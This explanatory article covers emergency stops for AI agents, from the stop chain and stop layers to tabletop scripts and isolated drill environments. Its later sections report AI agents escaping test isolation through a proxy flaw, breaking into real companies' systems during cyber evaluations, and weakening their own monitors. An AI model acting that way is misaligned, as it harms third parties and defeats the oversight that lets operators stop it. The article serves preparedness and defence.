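# Drills and tabletop exercises for emergency stop procedures

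## Emergency stops and the kinds of exercise that test them

An emergency stop is a procedure that quickly ends or suspends an automated system's activity because continuing may cause harm. Pressing the red button on a factory machine is a familiar example. Trading firms, chemical plants and companies that run AI agents also have emergency stops. AI agents are programs built on a language model that receive a goal, choose the steps themselves and act through other software. A stop can be a pause, which keeps the system's state (its record of what it was doing and how far it had got) so that work can resume, or a shutdown, which ends the running system.

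Organisations rehearse emergency stops because they seldom need one and have little time to learn the procedure when they do. Some rehearsals are tabletop discussions, and others are live tests with the real controls. The kind an organisation needs depends on which part of the stop is in doubt.

### The stop chain

The stop chain consists of the seven steps from the first sign of trouble to a confirmed halt: detect, acknowledge, decide, order, take effect, verify and hold. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, matches each one to a purchase order and sends approved payments to a bank service, which releases them in a batch every half hour. When an invoice lacks details, the agent starts a second agent that emails the supplier.

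At 14:02 a monitor detects that the agent has approved three invoices payable to a bank account added to the supplier's file that morning. At 14:06 an on-call engineer acknowledges the alert by opening it and taking responsibility for it. The duty manager in finance, who must decide whether to stop the agent, tries to find out whether the supplier has changed banks, and at 14:15 decides to stop it. At 14:17 the engineer gives the stop order, which here is a command that ends the agent's process. A stop order is the instruction or control action that an authorised person or an automatic trigger uses to start a stop.

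The process ends within seconds, and a dashboard would now show the agent as stopped. But nine payments are already in the bank service's queue, and they go out at 14:30. The second agent runs as a separate process and sends its last email at 14:34. The company then reaches the effective stop, the moment after which neither the system nor its delegated processes act and no queued work runs. The nine payments and the email are residual actions, which are actions that occur after the stop order.

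The last two steps are to verify the stop and to hold it. The engineer verifies it by comparing the bank's records and the mail server's log with the time of the order, since the agent's status page has already proved unreliable. Someone then has to hold the stop by making sure that nothing restarts the agent. Many servers restart a failed process automatically, and a well-meaning colleague can do the same by hand. Machine builders have a rule that resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, as set out in *Stop and emergency stop function*, guidance from the electric drive maker Kollmorgen.

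A faster kill command would have saved only seconds in the example, where people took 15 minutes to get from the alert to the order and the software took another 17 minutes to stop completely.

OpenAI overhauled its own emergency stop procedure after AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes as it goes, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule makes the decision easier because they must stop the agent if they are still unsure, but it may also leave the agent running for half an hour, which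 is a long time for software. OpenAI told Axios that it is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic trigger would remove the wait for a person to acknowledge the alert and decide, but a false alarm would also stop the work.

When people decide whether to make an emergency stop, they need to know beforehand that the decision is theirs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, told organisations in May 2026 to settle before deployment who owns an AI agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security vendor with an interest in the matter, said in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone has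 to be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting".

### Stop categories, and why an abrupt halt may be unsafe

Factory engineers distinguish stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines (EN 60204-1 in its European edition), defines three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises in a table. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so momentum and gravity determine how the machine comes to rest. A category 1 stop brings the machine to an orderly halt under power, then cuts the power once it is still. A category 2 stop is also orderly but leaves the drives powered.

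Only stop categories 0 and 1 may serve as emergency stops. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the component maker wenglor, reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. A product manual from the motor manufacturer JVL reproduces the relevant clause, under which a risk assessment of the particular machine determines the choice between 0 and 1, and the emergency stop overrides every other function in every mode.

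Speed favors a category 0 stop, but cutting the power can itself hurt someone. Kollmorgen says the energy must go off as fast as possible but "without causing any further hazards". The engineering blog post *Stop Categories* gives the standard example of a vertical axis that may collapse when its motor loses power and drop the tool it carries. Preventing this takes extra hardware, such as a mechanical brake. Other machines contain devices that need power to stay safe. The post recommends category 2 for ordinary stops on these machines, but warns that a live machine remains dangerous to anyone near it. The standards don't allow category 2 in an emergency, so the designer has to find another way to make such a machine safe without power.

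Stopping software abruptly can cause harm, just as cutting power to a machine can let a raised axis fall. Suppose the engineer kills the invoice agent after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it. The company's ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again when it restarts. In a stop modeled on category 1, the agent would take no new invoices, finish or reverse the current payment, and record its progress before losing access. This leaves a misbehaving system running for longer and relies on the suspect program to shut itself down properly. A time limit addresses most of this concern. The agent gets, say, 20 seconds to finish, and then a control outside it cuts it off regardless.

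The comparison with machinery is weaker for category 2, in which a robot halts but its motors stay powered. A paused agent that keeps its passwords and connections is in a similar state. But a robot may need power to hold its position, whereas an agent's state can stay in a file with everything switched off. A team can therefore pause an agent and still cut all its access, provided it saves the state first.

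Machinery practice also treats the emergency stop as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes it as a "complementary protective measure" that people use when the primary means of reducing risk have failed. An organisation that can stop its agent in two seconds still has to limit what the agent can do before it stops.

### Layers at which to stop a software agent

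Cutting the power will usually stop a machine, but an AI agent is harder to stop because it is spread over several systems, often belonging to different companies. The NCSC addressed this problem in interim advice, dated 20 August 2026 in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice followed a series of incidents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that researchers in a government-backed assessment in July counted 19 occasions, across 10 evaluation runs, on which AI agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. The worst was an attempt to tamper with an open-source project that other software depends on. It failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

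Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest press account of the advice. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately when they detect an incident or receive a report of one. It says ending the agent's process may not be enough, so organisations should also be able to restrict network access quickly and cut communication between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model. Adding credentials and hardware, which the NCSC treats mainly as matters of containment, gives five layers at which an organisation can stop an agent.

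The process is the running program. Ending it is quick but does not stop other processes the agent has started or work it has delegated.

Credentials are the keys, access grants and logged-in sessions that let the agent act on other systems. The NCSC counts these as part of the agent's "blast radius", the area it could damage, and recommends a separate identity for each agent and the shortest workable lifetime for each credential. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that separate identities let staff tell which agent did something odd and switch off only that one. Revoking a credential does not always take effect at once. *What should teams do when AI agent access needs to be cut*, from NHIMG, a trade site on identity management, warns that cached tokens and delegated permissions can keep working after the operator decides to stop the agent.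 It advises teams to end the session, revoke the linked authorisations and remove the integration.

Cutting network access prevents the agent from reaching anything outside its own machine. Heaton describes the NCSC's four levels of network access, which determine how much there is to cut. At level 1, the agent has unrestricted internet access. At level 2, it can reach an approved list of destinations. At level 3, it can reach only the service that runs its model. At level 4, it has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox, the contained environment where the agent works.

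The link to the model is a separate target because most agents send each decision to a language model running elsewhere. If the link is cut, the agent cannot choose a next step, but any script it has already launched will keep running. At level 3 the agent reaches the model over its only network connection, so cutting that connection removes both network and model access. At level 4 the model runs alongside the agent, so cutting the network does not disconnect them, and the team has to stop the model or switch off the machine.

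Hardware is the last layer. The NCSC's advice on isolation ranges from agents that share a computer with other work to agents on dedicated hardware. The difference matters in an emergency because a responder will hesitate to stop an agent if that means shutting down other departments' systems too. Organisations can also disconnect the assets they want to protect. Professional Security's *Containing AI agents of chaos*, which reads as a vendor's case for its kind of product, proposes that security alerts should trigger the physical disconnection of production databases and live backups, which protects them whether or not the agent has stopped.

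More layers give more protection if one fails. One reason to expect failures, according to the NCSC, is that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. But even all five layers together may not stop an action that the agent has already handed to another service. At the invoice company, cutting the network at 14:17 would have prevented the email at 14:34 but not the nine payments, which were already with the bank service. Revoking the agent's credentials would have blocked the payments only if the service checked authorisation again at release, and many do not. The company needed a further control, an instruction to the bank service to hold the batch.

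Not every agent needs the whole chain. The NCSC distinguishes agents whose actions a person approves beforehand, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that run without human review. Refusing the next approval is usually enough to stop the first kind. Stopping the second kind depends on someone watching, so the NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours. The third kind needs automatic detection and probably an automatic stop order as well.

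### Types of exercise

Two US government sources supply most of the vocabulary for rehearsals. In *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (SP 800-84), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) reserve "test" for systems and "exercise" for plans and the people who carry them out. A test uses measurable criteria to check that a system or component works, in conditions as close to normal operation as possible. Their examples include removing power from a component and timing a chain of emergency phone calls. An exercise simulates an emergency. They warn that many people use the two words interchangeably.

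Civil emergency planners use the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020) from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It has seven types of exercise in two families, according to TechTarget's *Tabletop exercise (TTX)*. Seminars, workshops, tabletops and games are discussion-based, while drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises are operations-based. In operations-based exercises, participants actually react to the scenario, for instance by opening communications or mobilising staff, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*.

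A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which the people responsible talk through their response to a scenario without operating real systems. A drill is a supervised activity that tests a single operation within a single organisation, such as a fire department practising decontamination. This is the HSEEP definition, as reproduced by NACCHO, the US association of county and city health officials. In a stop drill, people operate the actual controls for one stop procedure while observers measure what the system does, so the drill is a test in NIST's sense as well as a rehearsal for the staff.

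Functional exercises also test coordination. In the HSEEP version, command centres work together on an unfolding emergency with no responders in the field. In NIST's version, staff perform their duties in a simulated operational environment. Planners introduce new information, called injects, at set moments. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1110-2-13* contrasts the functional exercise, which has time limits and is deliberately stressful, with the tabletop, where participants can stop and talk at any point. Full-scale exercises also send people and equipment into the field.

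Applied to an emergency stop, the four types compare as follows.

| Exercise | What it can show | What it costs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Whether people know who decides, on what evidence and whom to call; contradictions in the procedure | A prepared scenario and a few hours of the decision-makers' time | Whether any control works, or how long the stop really takes |
| Drill | Whether one control halts the system, how fast, and with how much residual action | A safe test environment, invented work for the system, observers | Whether managers would have ordered the stop; how other teams would cope |
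| Functional | Whether several teams pass on alerts, decisions and orders correctly under time pressure | A detailed script of injects and several teams at once | Whether the real equipment responds, where the exercise simulates it |
| Full-scale | Whether the whole chain holds together with staff and equipment in action | The most preparation and disruption, with some risk of causing an incident | How the chain performs in a different scenario, or on a day when nobody expects it |

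Cost affects how often organisations run each kind of exercise. The Corps of Engineers schedules tabletops every year and functional exercises every four years. Grance and colleagues put training first, then exercises, then tests, because people should know their roles before they practise them. That order suits an emergency stop well enough, but an organisation that starts with tabletops may never move beyond them. In a tabletop at the invoice company, the engineer says "I stop the agent", and the discussion moves on to what to tell the supplier without anyone trying the stop.

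Only an exercise gives evidence of what happens when people follow a written procedure. The invoice company's procedure might sensibly require the duty manager to order the stop and the on-call engineer to end the agent's process. Both could follow it exactly and nine payments would still leave at 14:30, because whoever wrote the procedure did not know about the queue. A drill with invented invoices would reveal the queue once an observer checked what the bank service did after the order.

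## Tabletop exercises: rehearsing the decision to stop

At the invoice company, the duty manager's doubts about a supplier's bank account took up most of the 15 minutes between the alert and the stop order. A tabletop exercise can reveal such a delay before an emergency, because the people who would make the decision work through it together.

### Building the exercise

A planner starts by choosing one question to answer with the exercise. Howard Foard, who directs wargames and exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, asks clients why they want a tabletop, according to IT Brew reporter Hurley. "Are we ready for an AI incident?" is too broad, because almost any discussion will seem to answer it. The invoice company could ask who can order the agent to stop on a Friday night, and whether the order would come before the next batch of payments goes out.

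The planner then turns the question into objectives that an observer can mark as met or not met. For example, an observer can mark "the engineer finds the name of tonight's decision-maker without help" but not "improve awareness of the stop procedure". Brian Donohue of the security company Daylight Security told Hurley that teams without a clear aim "end up just kind of playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Hurley also cites a white paper from CYGNVS, which sells an incident-response platform, that recommends setting the success criteria beforehand and using measures such as response time and correct escalation. Response time means little in most of a tabletop, because people may spend twelve minutes discussing a two-minute task or describe an hour's work in one sentence. Escalation is easier to judge, because an observer can check whether participants name the right person.

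The scenario should be believable, and it need not include an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, and companies may keep attacks quiet, so the true share is uncertain. Still, a company that rehearses only for attacks will be poorly prepared for an agent that misreads its instructions.

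The participants should be the people who would hold each role in a real emergency, along with their deputies. A deputy may have to make the decision without ever having read the procedure, but deputies are easy to leave out because their roles seem to be covered already.

A facilitator leads the discussion and delivers the injects. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) recommends an informal, "stress-free" setting, which makes it easier for people to admit that they don't know something. The facilitator should not be the person who wrote the procedure, who will be tempted to give the right answer whenever the discussion pauses. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) suggests a separate recorder, so that the facilitator can concentrate on the discussion, and asks evaluators to keep an accurate written record of actions and decisions. Evaluators work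 best from a sheet that lists the expected actions.

The injects go into a timed script called a master scenario events list, which O'Reilly's *Sample Zero Trust Master Scenario Events List* traces to the NIST guide by Grance and colleagues. For each inject, the planner records when it arrives, who receives it and what that person should do. A good inject rules out the obvious response. Betsy Soehren Jones, who runs tabletops for energy companies at the consultancy West Monroe, told Hurley that hers range from a chief information officer stuck in an elevator to a cyberattack during a natural disaster.

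The debrief follows immediately, while people still remember what confused them. The facilitator goes through the objectives one at a time and asks the observers what they saw. General feedback forms are a poor substitute because people can give high ratings to a pleasant meeting that revealed nothing. DomPrep, a publication on emergency preparedness, criticises a sample FEMA form that asks participants to rate eight general statements with no direct link to the exercise's objectives. Every gap is recorded as a finding, with an owner, a severity, a deadline and a condition for closing it.

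### Questions to ask about a stop procedure

When the facilitator asks who may order the stop, participants should answer with a person's name. A title such as "the duty manager" doesn't help at night if three people each believe someone else is on duty.

That person also needs to know how much evidence is enough. Brennen points out that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, so a rule that requires people to establish the cause first would leave the system running. A more practical rule is based on what the system is doing, such as paying an account added the same day, and sets a deadline for stopping it if people are still unsure. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works this way. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger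 an emergency response. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI, and recommends that developers set escalation protocols and train on them regularly.

Participants then have to show how they would reach each other at night. Foard warns that the systems people use to coordinate may themselves be unavailable during an incident. The stop itself can cause this problem. If the invoice agent shares a login with the finance team, revoking it may also lock the team out of the chat channel where they are managing the emergency. A printed list of phone numbers is a simple precaution.

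The group should also work out what else the stop would disrupt. Suppose the bank service can only hold whole batches, and the company pays wages in the same batch as its other payments. A manager who learns this five minutes before the batch leaves will hesitate to stop it. If the company learns it in a tabletop exercise, it can move the wages to a separate batch.

The organization must tell some outsiders about the incident, and the law may set a deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the reporting rules for large AI developers. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for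 serious cybersecurity breaches. An AI developer's tabletop should therefore establish who decides that an incident is reportable and who files the report if that person is busy with the stop. The invoice company faces different obligations, but it will at least have to call its bank and the affected suppliers.

The last question is who may authorise a restart. Several people should have the power to stop the agent, since a mistaken stop usually does no more harm than delaying some payments. Only someone who has seen evidence that the fault is gone should restart it. Brennen recommends writing a short-term containment plan before deployment, for handling the system while nobody yet understands the failure. She also wants the incident policy to cover when to keep watching a faulty system and when to interrupt it. A group that has never discussed this may disagree in an emergency, with the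 engineers wanting to collect evidence and the finance team wanting the agent off.

### A 90-minute script for the invoice agent

The scenario takes place on the last Friday of the month, and the bank service's next batch leaves at 21:30. The people in the room are the on-call engineer, the duty manager, the head of purchasing, the manager of the bank service contract, a facilitator and two observers. The duty manager's deputy is at home and knows only that an exercise call may come this week.

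The facilitator spends ten minutes on the rules. Participants play themselves, use only the documents and phone numbers they would have at home, and touch no live controls. The five injects take the next 64 minutes.

| Minutes | Scenario time | Inject | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–22 | 21:05 | A monitor reports four approved invoices payable to a bank account that someone added today. The amounts match the purchase orders, and the mailbox contains an email from the supplier announcing a new bank. | The engineer reads out the condition for a stop from the written procedure, says whether the alert meets it and names tonight's decision-maker. |
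| 22–34 | 21:10 | The duty manager is on a flight and may not speak for the rest of the scenario. | The engineer finds the deputy's number without help and phones it. Within five minutes the deputy answers and confirms having the authority to order the stop. |
| 34–48 | 21:15 | The head of purchasing objects that a parts supplier will withhold Monday's delivery unless its payment leaves tonight. | Within five minutes the deputy orders the stop, gives a reason and names someone to deal with the parts supplier. |
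| 48–62 | 21:20 | The bank service reports that the four payments are already in its queue. It will hold a batch only for someone on its list of authorised callers. | The contract manager shows that a person on the list is reachable tonight and finds in the contract how much notice the bank service needs. |
| 62–74 | 21:26 | The facilitator shows a picture of the dashboard, which reads "stopped", and adds nothing. | Before anyone declares a halt, someone asks for the bank's records and the mail server's log and names a person who can get them. |

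The alert is ambiguous because a genuine change of bank and a fraud would look the same at this point. Someone will probably suggest calling the supplier. The facilitator allows it and reports that nobody picks up, so the group has to use the company's rule for deciding under uncertainty. If the company has no rule, the observers record that, and the facilitator supplies a temporary rule to stop if the doubt remains at 21:20. Whenever the group has been stuck for about three minutes, the facilitator similarly notes the gap, provides the missing fact and moves on, so that the first failure doesn't use up the whole session.

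The call to the deputy is real, so it gives a realistic measure of how long reaching the deputy takes. If the deputy doesn't answer, the observers mark the objective as not met, and another manager plays the deputy so that the exercise can continue.

The head of purchasing should argue the objection seriously, because the deputy will learn little from answering a weak one. The deputy may still refuse to order the stop. Since nobody has confirmed the new account, refusing breaks the rule and fails the objective, but participants should discuss in the debrief whether the deputy or the rule was wrong.

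The contract manager's task is the most likely to go badly. The authorised callers may have left the company, or the contract may promise support only in office hours. The company can then fix either problem with its bank.

The false dashboard tests whether participants relax too early. If they declare a halt, the facilitator hands them a copy of an email that the second agent has just sent to a supplier. They then have to work out which process is still running and who can end it.

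The final 16 minutes are for the debrief. Before anyone speaks, each participant writes down who may authorise the agent's restart on Monday morning. If they name different people, that disagreement is another finding.

### Exercises on AI incidents

Governments have run into the same problems on a larger scale. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, an equally capable rival with few safety constraints appeared as an open-weight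 model, which anyone can download and run. The governments had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but it was useless against the rival.

The officials struggled to say when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis. Without an agreed trigger, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They were also reluctant to act against FlowGPT's developer, because the state had funded it and would have to admit a failure. They had no reliable way to evaluate the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of the risks. The discussions also covered open-weight misuse, the protection of critical infrastructure, how to use the crisis to achieve lasting reform, and how widely to share intelligence with other countries.

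Priorities from the sessions included agreed escalation thresholds, independent technical expertise and better information from developers. Officials also found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. The designers wrote the conflict of interest into the scenario, so its prominence is unsurprising. The trouble over thresholds is more informative, because a trigger agreed beforehand would have shortened that debate.

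RAND's American exercises dealt more directly with shutting systems down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs designed for 10 to 16 people, who played the president's senior national security advisers and needed no preparation. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. Dedicated notetakers recorded the discussion, and at the end the facilitator asked the players to reassess their first decisions.

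In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected kinds of system. They wanted to know how to shut down only the riskiest ones. They also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the country had not done the thinking needed for one. Groups with very different members shared the doubt about a wide shutdown, including one made up entirely of current and former officials and another with one official and 11 analysts. However, the scenario had prompted players to consider a shutdown by raising the possibility.

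The players' preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. But they identified measures that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. A company can look for similar measures in its own tabletop. The invoice company, for example, should hold the suspicious payments whether the cause is fraud or a software fault.

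A simulation in Washington in April 2025 gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one attendee, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. He thought it seemed impossible to write one that would cover every threat. An emergency stop procedure is narrower, since it only has to halt the system.

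AI companies have taken part in tabletops since at least June 2024, when CISA held the US government's first one with the private sector on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia to work through a cyberattack on a system that used AI. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the FBI. The exercise focused on sharing information between organisations. An official told Axios that one benefit was that officials and companies learned whom to contact in each other's organisations (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*).

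A second exercise tested a draft playbook for responding to such incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency's web page on the two exercises, describes the scenario for the first but not the second. The page has no after-action report for either, so outsiders cannot see which decisions went wrong.

Brennen of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a shorter, 60-minute role-play. In it, a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting faked videos is biased while people are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. This scenario is a useful alternative to the usual cyberattack because the tool is still running normally and stopping it would deprive people of a judgment they urgently need. Brennen's slides include no results from the sessions.

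Even less is public about exercises inside the AI laboratories. In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that in the company's preparedness exercises "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The statement included no scenario, participants, results or mention of practising the decision to stop a model. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* describes the planning at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies as preparation for the public and political response to a disaster. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*. The laboratories may well rehearse stops in private, but they have not released enough for outsiders to judge the quality of any rehearsals.

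### What people say they would do

The main objection to tabletops is that people may not be able to do what they say they would. An engineer who says "I stop the agent" may have an expired password. The relaxed setting adds to the problem, since everyone is awake and most of the people needed are already there. The players in RAND's American exercises could not have learned through discussion alone whether a wide shutdown was possible.

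Defenders of tabletops can reply that discussion takes the least staff time to find out where authority is unclear. Eight people in a 90-minute session use 12 hours of working time, plus preparation. A drill takes more setting up and may not reveal the problem, because a drill of the controls often begins when someone gives the stop order. The invoice company could pass such a drill every month without knowing who may give that order on a Friday night.

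The reply is convincing for authority because knowing who decides is part of carrying out the procedure. If the engineer can't name the decision-maker in a quiet room with the procedure on the table, they are unlikely to find it easier in a real emergency. A missing threshold or an outdated list of authorised callers is also unlikely to be easier to deal with then.

A good performance in an exercise is weaker evidence than a poor one, because the deputy who orders the stop doesn't have to explain a missed delivery afterwards and might hesitate when the loss is real. Smith and colleagues report that players who were unsure whether more attacks would follow leaned towards aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. Those players might have chosen differently if the disruption had been real.

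Planners can narrow the gap by making a few steps real, as the script does with the phone call. Observers should also list every claim participants make about a control. At the invoice company, that list would probably include "the command stops both agents" and "the bank will hold a batch already in the queue". Someone has to test both claims without putting real payments at risk.

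## Isolated test environments and fictional actions

To test the two claims from its tabletop, the invoice company has to start some work and interrupt it. If the engineer interrupts the live agent on a busy afternoon, the company may pay some suppliers twice and others not at all. Pressing a button on a training screen that isn't connected to an agent is safe, but it doesn't show whether the stop works.

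A good drill uses the real stop control on invented work. The engineer logs in and gives the stop command as usual, but the agent being stopped is paying suppliers who don't exist. These payments are fictional actions, which look and run like real work but affect only invented accounts, messages or equipment. They take place in an isolated environment, a test setting that cannot reach real systems, people, money or data.

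In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill of this kind for internet providers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, then withdraws its permission halfway through, while a message to a vendor is pending and an account update is queued. The test is demanding because this unfinished work would expose a queue like the one at the bank service. Tsipursky, who runs a consultancy on avoiding disasters, is giving an opinion and reports no results. He gives broadcasters similar advice in TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live*, where trainees practise off air with a mock event log and never set off a real emergency alert.

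The engineer should use their own login, since a special training account would hide the fact that their password had expired. But the stop command then has to enter the test environment from outside, which requires an opening in the isolation. The opening should let the command in and only a confirmation out.

### Building the environment

The builder of the test environment first invents the suppliers, bank accounts, invoices and email addresses. Copying real invoices and changing the names is quicker, but one overlooked phone number can lead to a real person. An invented name can also belong to somebody. Internet standards reserve a few web and email address endings, including .test and .example, that nobody can register, so a message sent to one of these addresses can't reach a stranger even if the isolation fails. However, these endings make the suppliers look less real to the agent.

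The test agent gets its own credentials, which work only on the imitation services and expire when the drill is due to end. Its permissions match the live agent's, including the payment limit and the right to start a second agent. In some systems, a proxy (a go-between server) adds the credentials to each request, so the agent never holds them. Turner lists this among the NCSC's suggestions. If the live system works this way, the test system should too, or a drill that revokes credentials will test the wrong mechanism.

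The builder also sets up stand-in services, an imitation bank and an imitation mail server. Each one answers requests as the real service would and records every request with its time. A mistake in an imitation can ruin the drill without anyone noticing. If the builder doesn't know that the bank service releases payments every half hour, the imitation will release them at once, and the drill will never reveal the queue. Someone should therefore compare the imitation with the real service's records and contract, or ask whether the bank offers its own test service. They need to find out how long payments wait, whether anyone can recall them, and whether the bank checks the agent's authorisation again at release. Even a perfect imitation can't show whether the bank's staff would answer the phone and hold a batch, so the bank has to take part in the drill to test that.

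The environment should have no outbound connection. The NCSC recommends denying network access by default and, for especially risky work, downloading the tools and information first and then disconnecting the environment altogether. An invoice agent whose model runs at another company needs one exception, the connection to that model. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies advise a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for any connection an agent requires.

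An agent may also be able to escape the test environment through a gateway. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that served their supposedly isolated environment. The invoice agent is unlikely to try anything similar, but the builder should still allow as few such connections as possible.

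The drill needs a clock and a log outside the machines under test. A pause may freeze the clock of the machine it stops, and a five-second stop can't be measured with two clocks that differ by ten seconds. The agent must not be able to change the log. An executive at the security vendor Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past. He recommends relying on the receiving system's log and treating the agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim. In the drill, the receiving systems are the imitation bank and mail server, so their logs should go straight to a machine that the agent can't reach.

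Before the drill, the planner writes down the conditions for aborting it. These should include any request to an outside address, any real name or account number in the log, and any failure of the log. A named person watches throughout and can abort the drill without asking anyone. Aborting must not depend on the stop control, because that control may have failed. A switch that cuts power to the whole test environment is crude but suitable, since only the log needs saving and it is stored elsewhere.

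To clean up, the team first copies the log, then revokes the test credentials, deletes the environment and looks for anything the agents left behind, such as scheduled jobs, access grants or unsent messages. A payment left in the imitation queue could look like a residual action in the next drill. The October practices recommend using infrastructure once and then discarding it, which makes such leftovers less likely.

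For the invoice company, the environment should resemble production in some respects and differ from it in others.

| Element | What must match production | What must not |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Payment limit, approval rules, right to start a second agent | The agents' credentials, which open only the stand-in services |
| Queues | Batch times, delays, rules for recalling a payment | The money and the accounts that receive it |
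| Delegation | A second agent that starts in the same way and runs as a separate process | The suppliers it emails |
| Stop control | The command, the software version, the engineer's login | The target, and the colour and label of the screen |
| Staff | The people on call, with their own phones and passwords | The outsiders they would contact, whom colleagues play |

### The Irregular evaluations

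In 2026 four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to involve only fictional ones. Irregular, a contractor that tests unreleased models for security risks, ran the tests, which included capture-the-flag challenges. In these, a model must break into a made-up organisation's computers and retrieve hidden information. Like stop drills, these tests relied on confining a real capability to a fictional target.

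Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of test environments that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with another company, Irregular. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the access. The models mostly treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

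After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and began to review 141,006 past test runs. It found six runs in which models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Four of the six runs affected one company, whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. The models took login details and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that remained public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, a model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and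 broke into one company's application. The two victims that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

OpenAI also blames a misconfigured test environment. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and that the model attacked the real website by mistake. Meta blamed an error by Irregular for its own model's breach, Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Google was the last to disclose a breach. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

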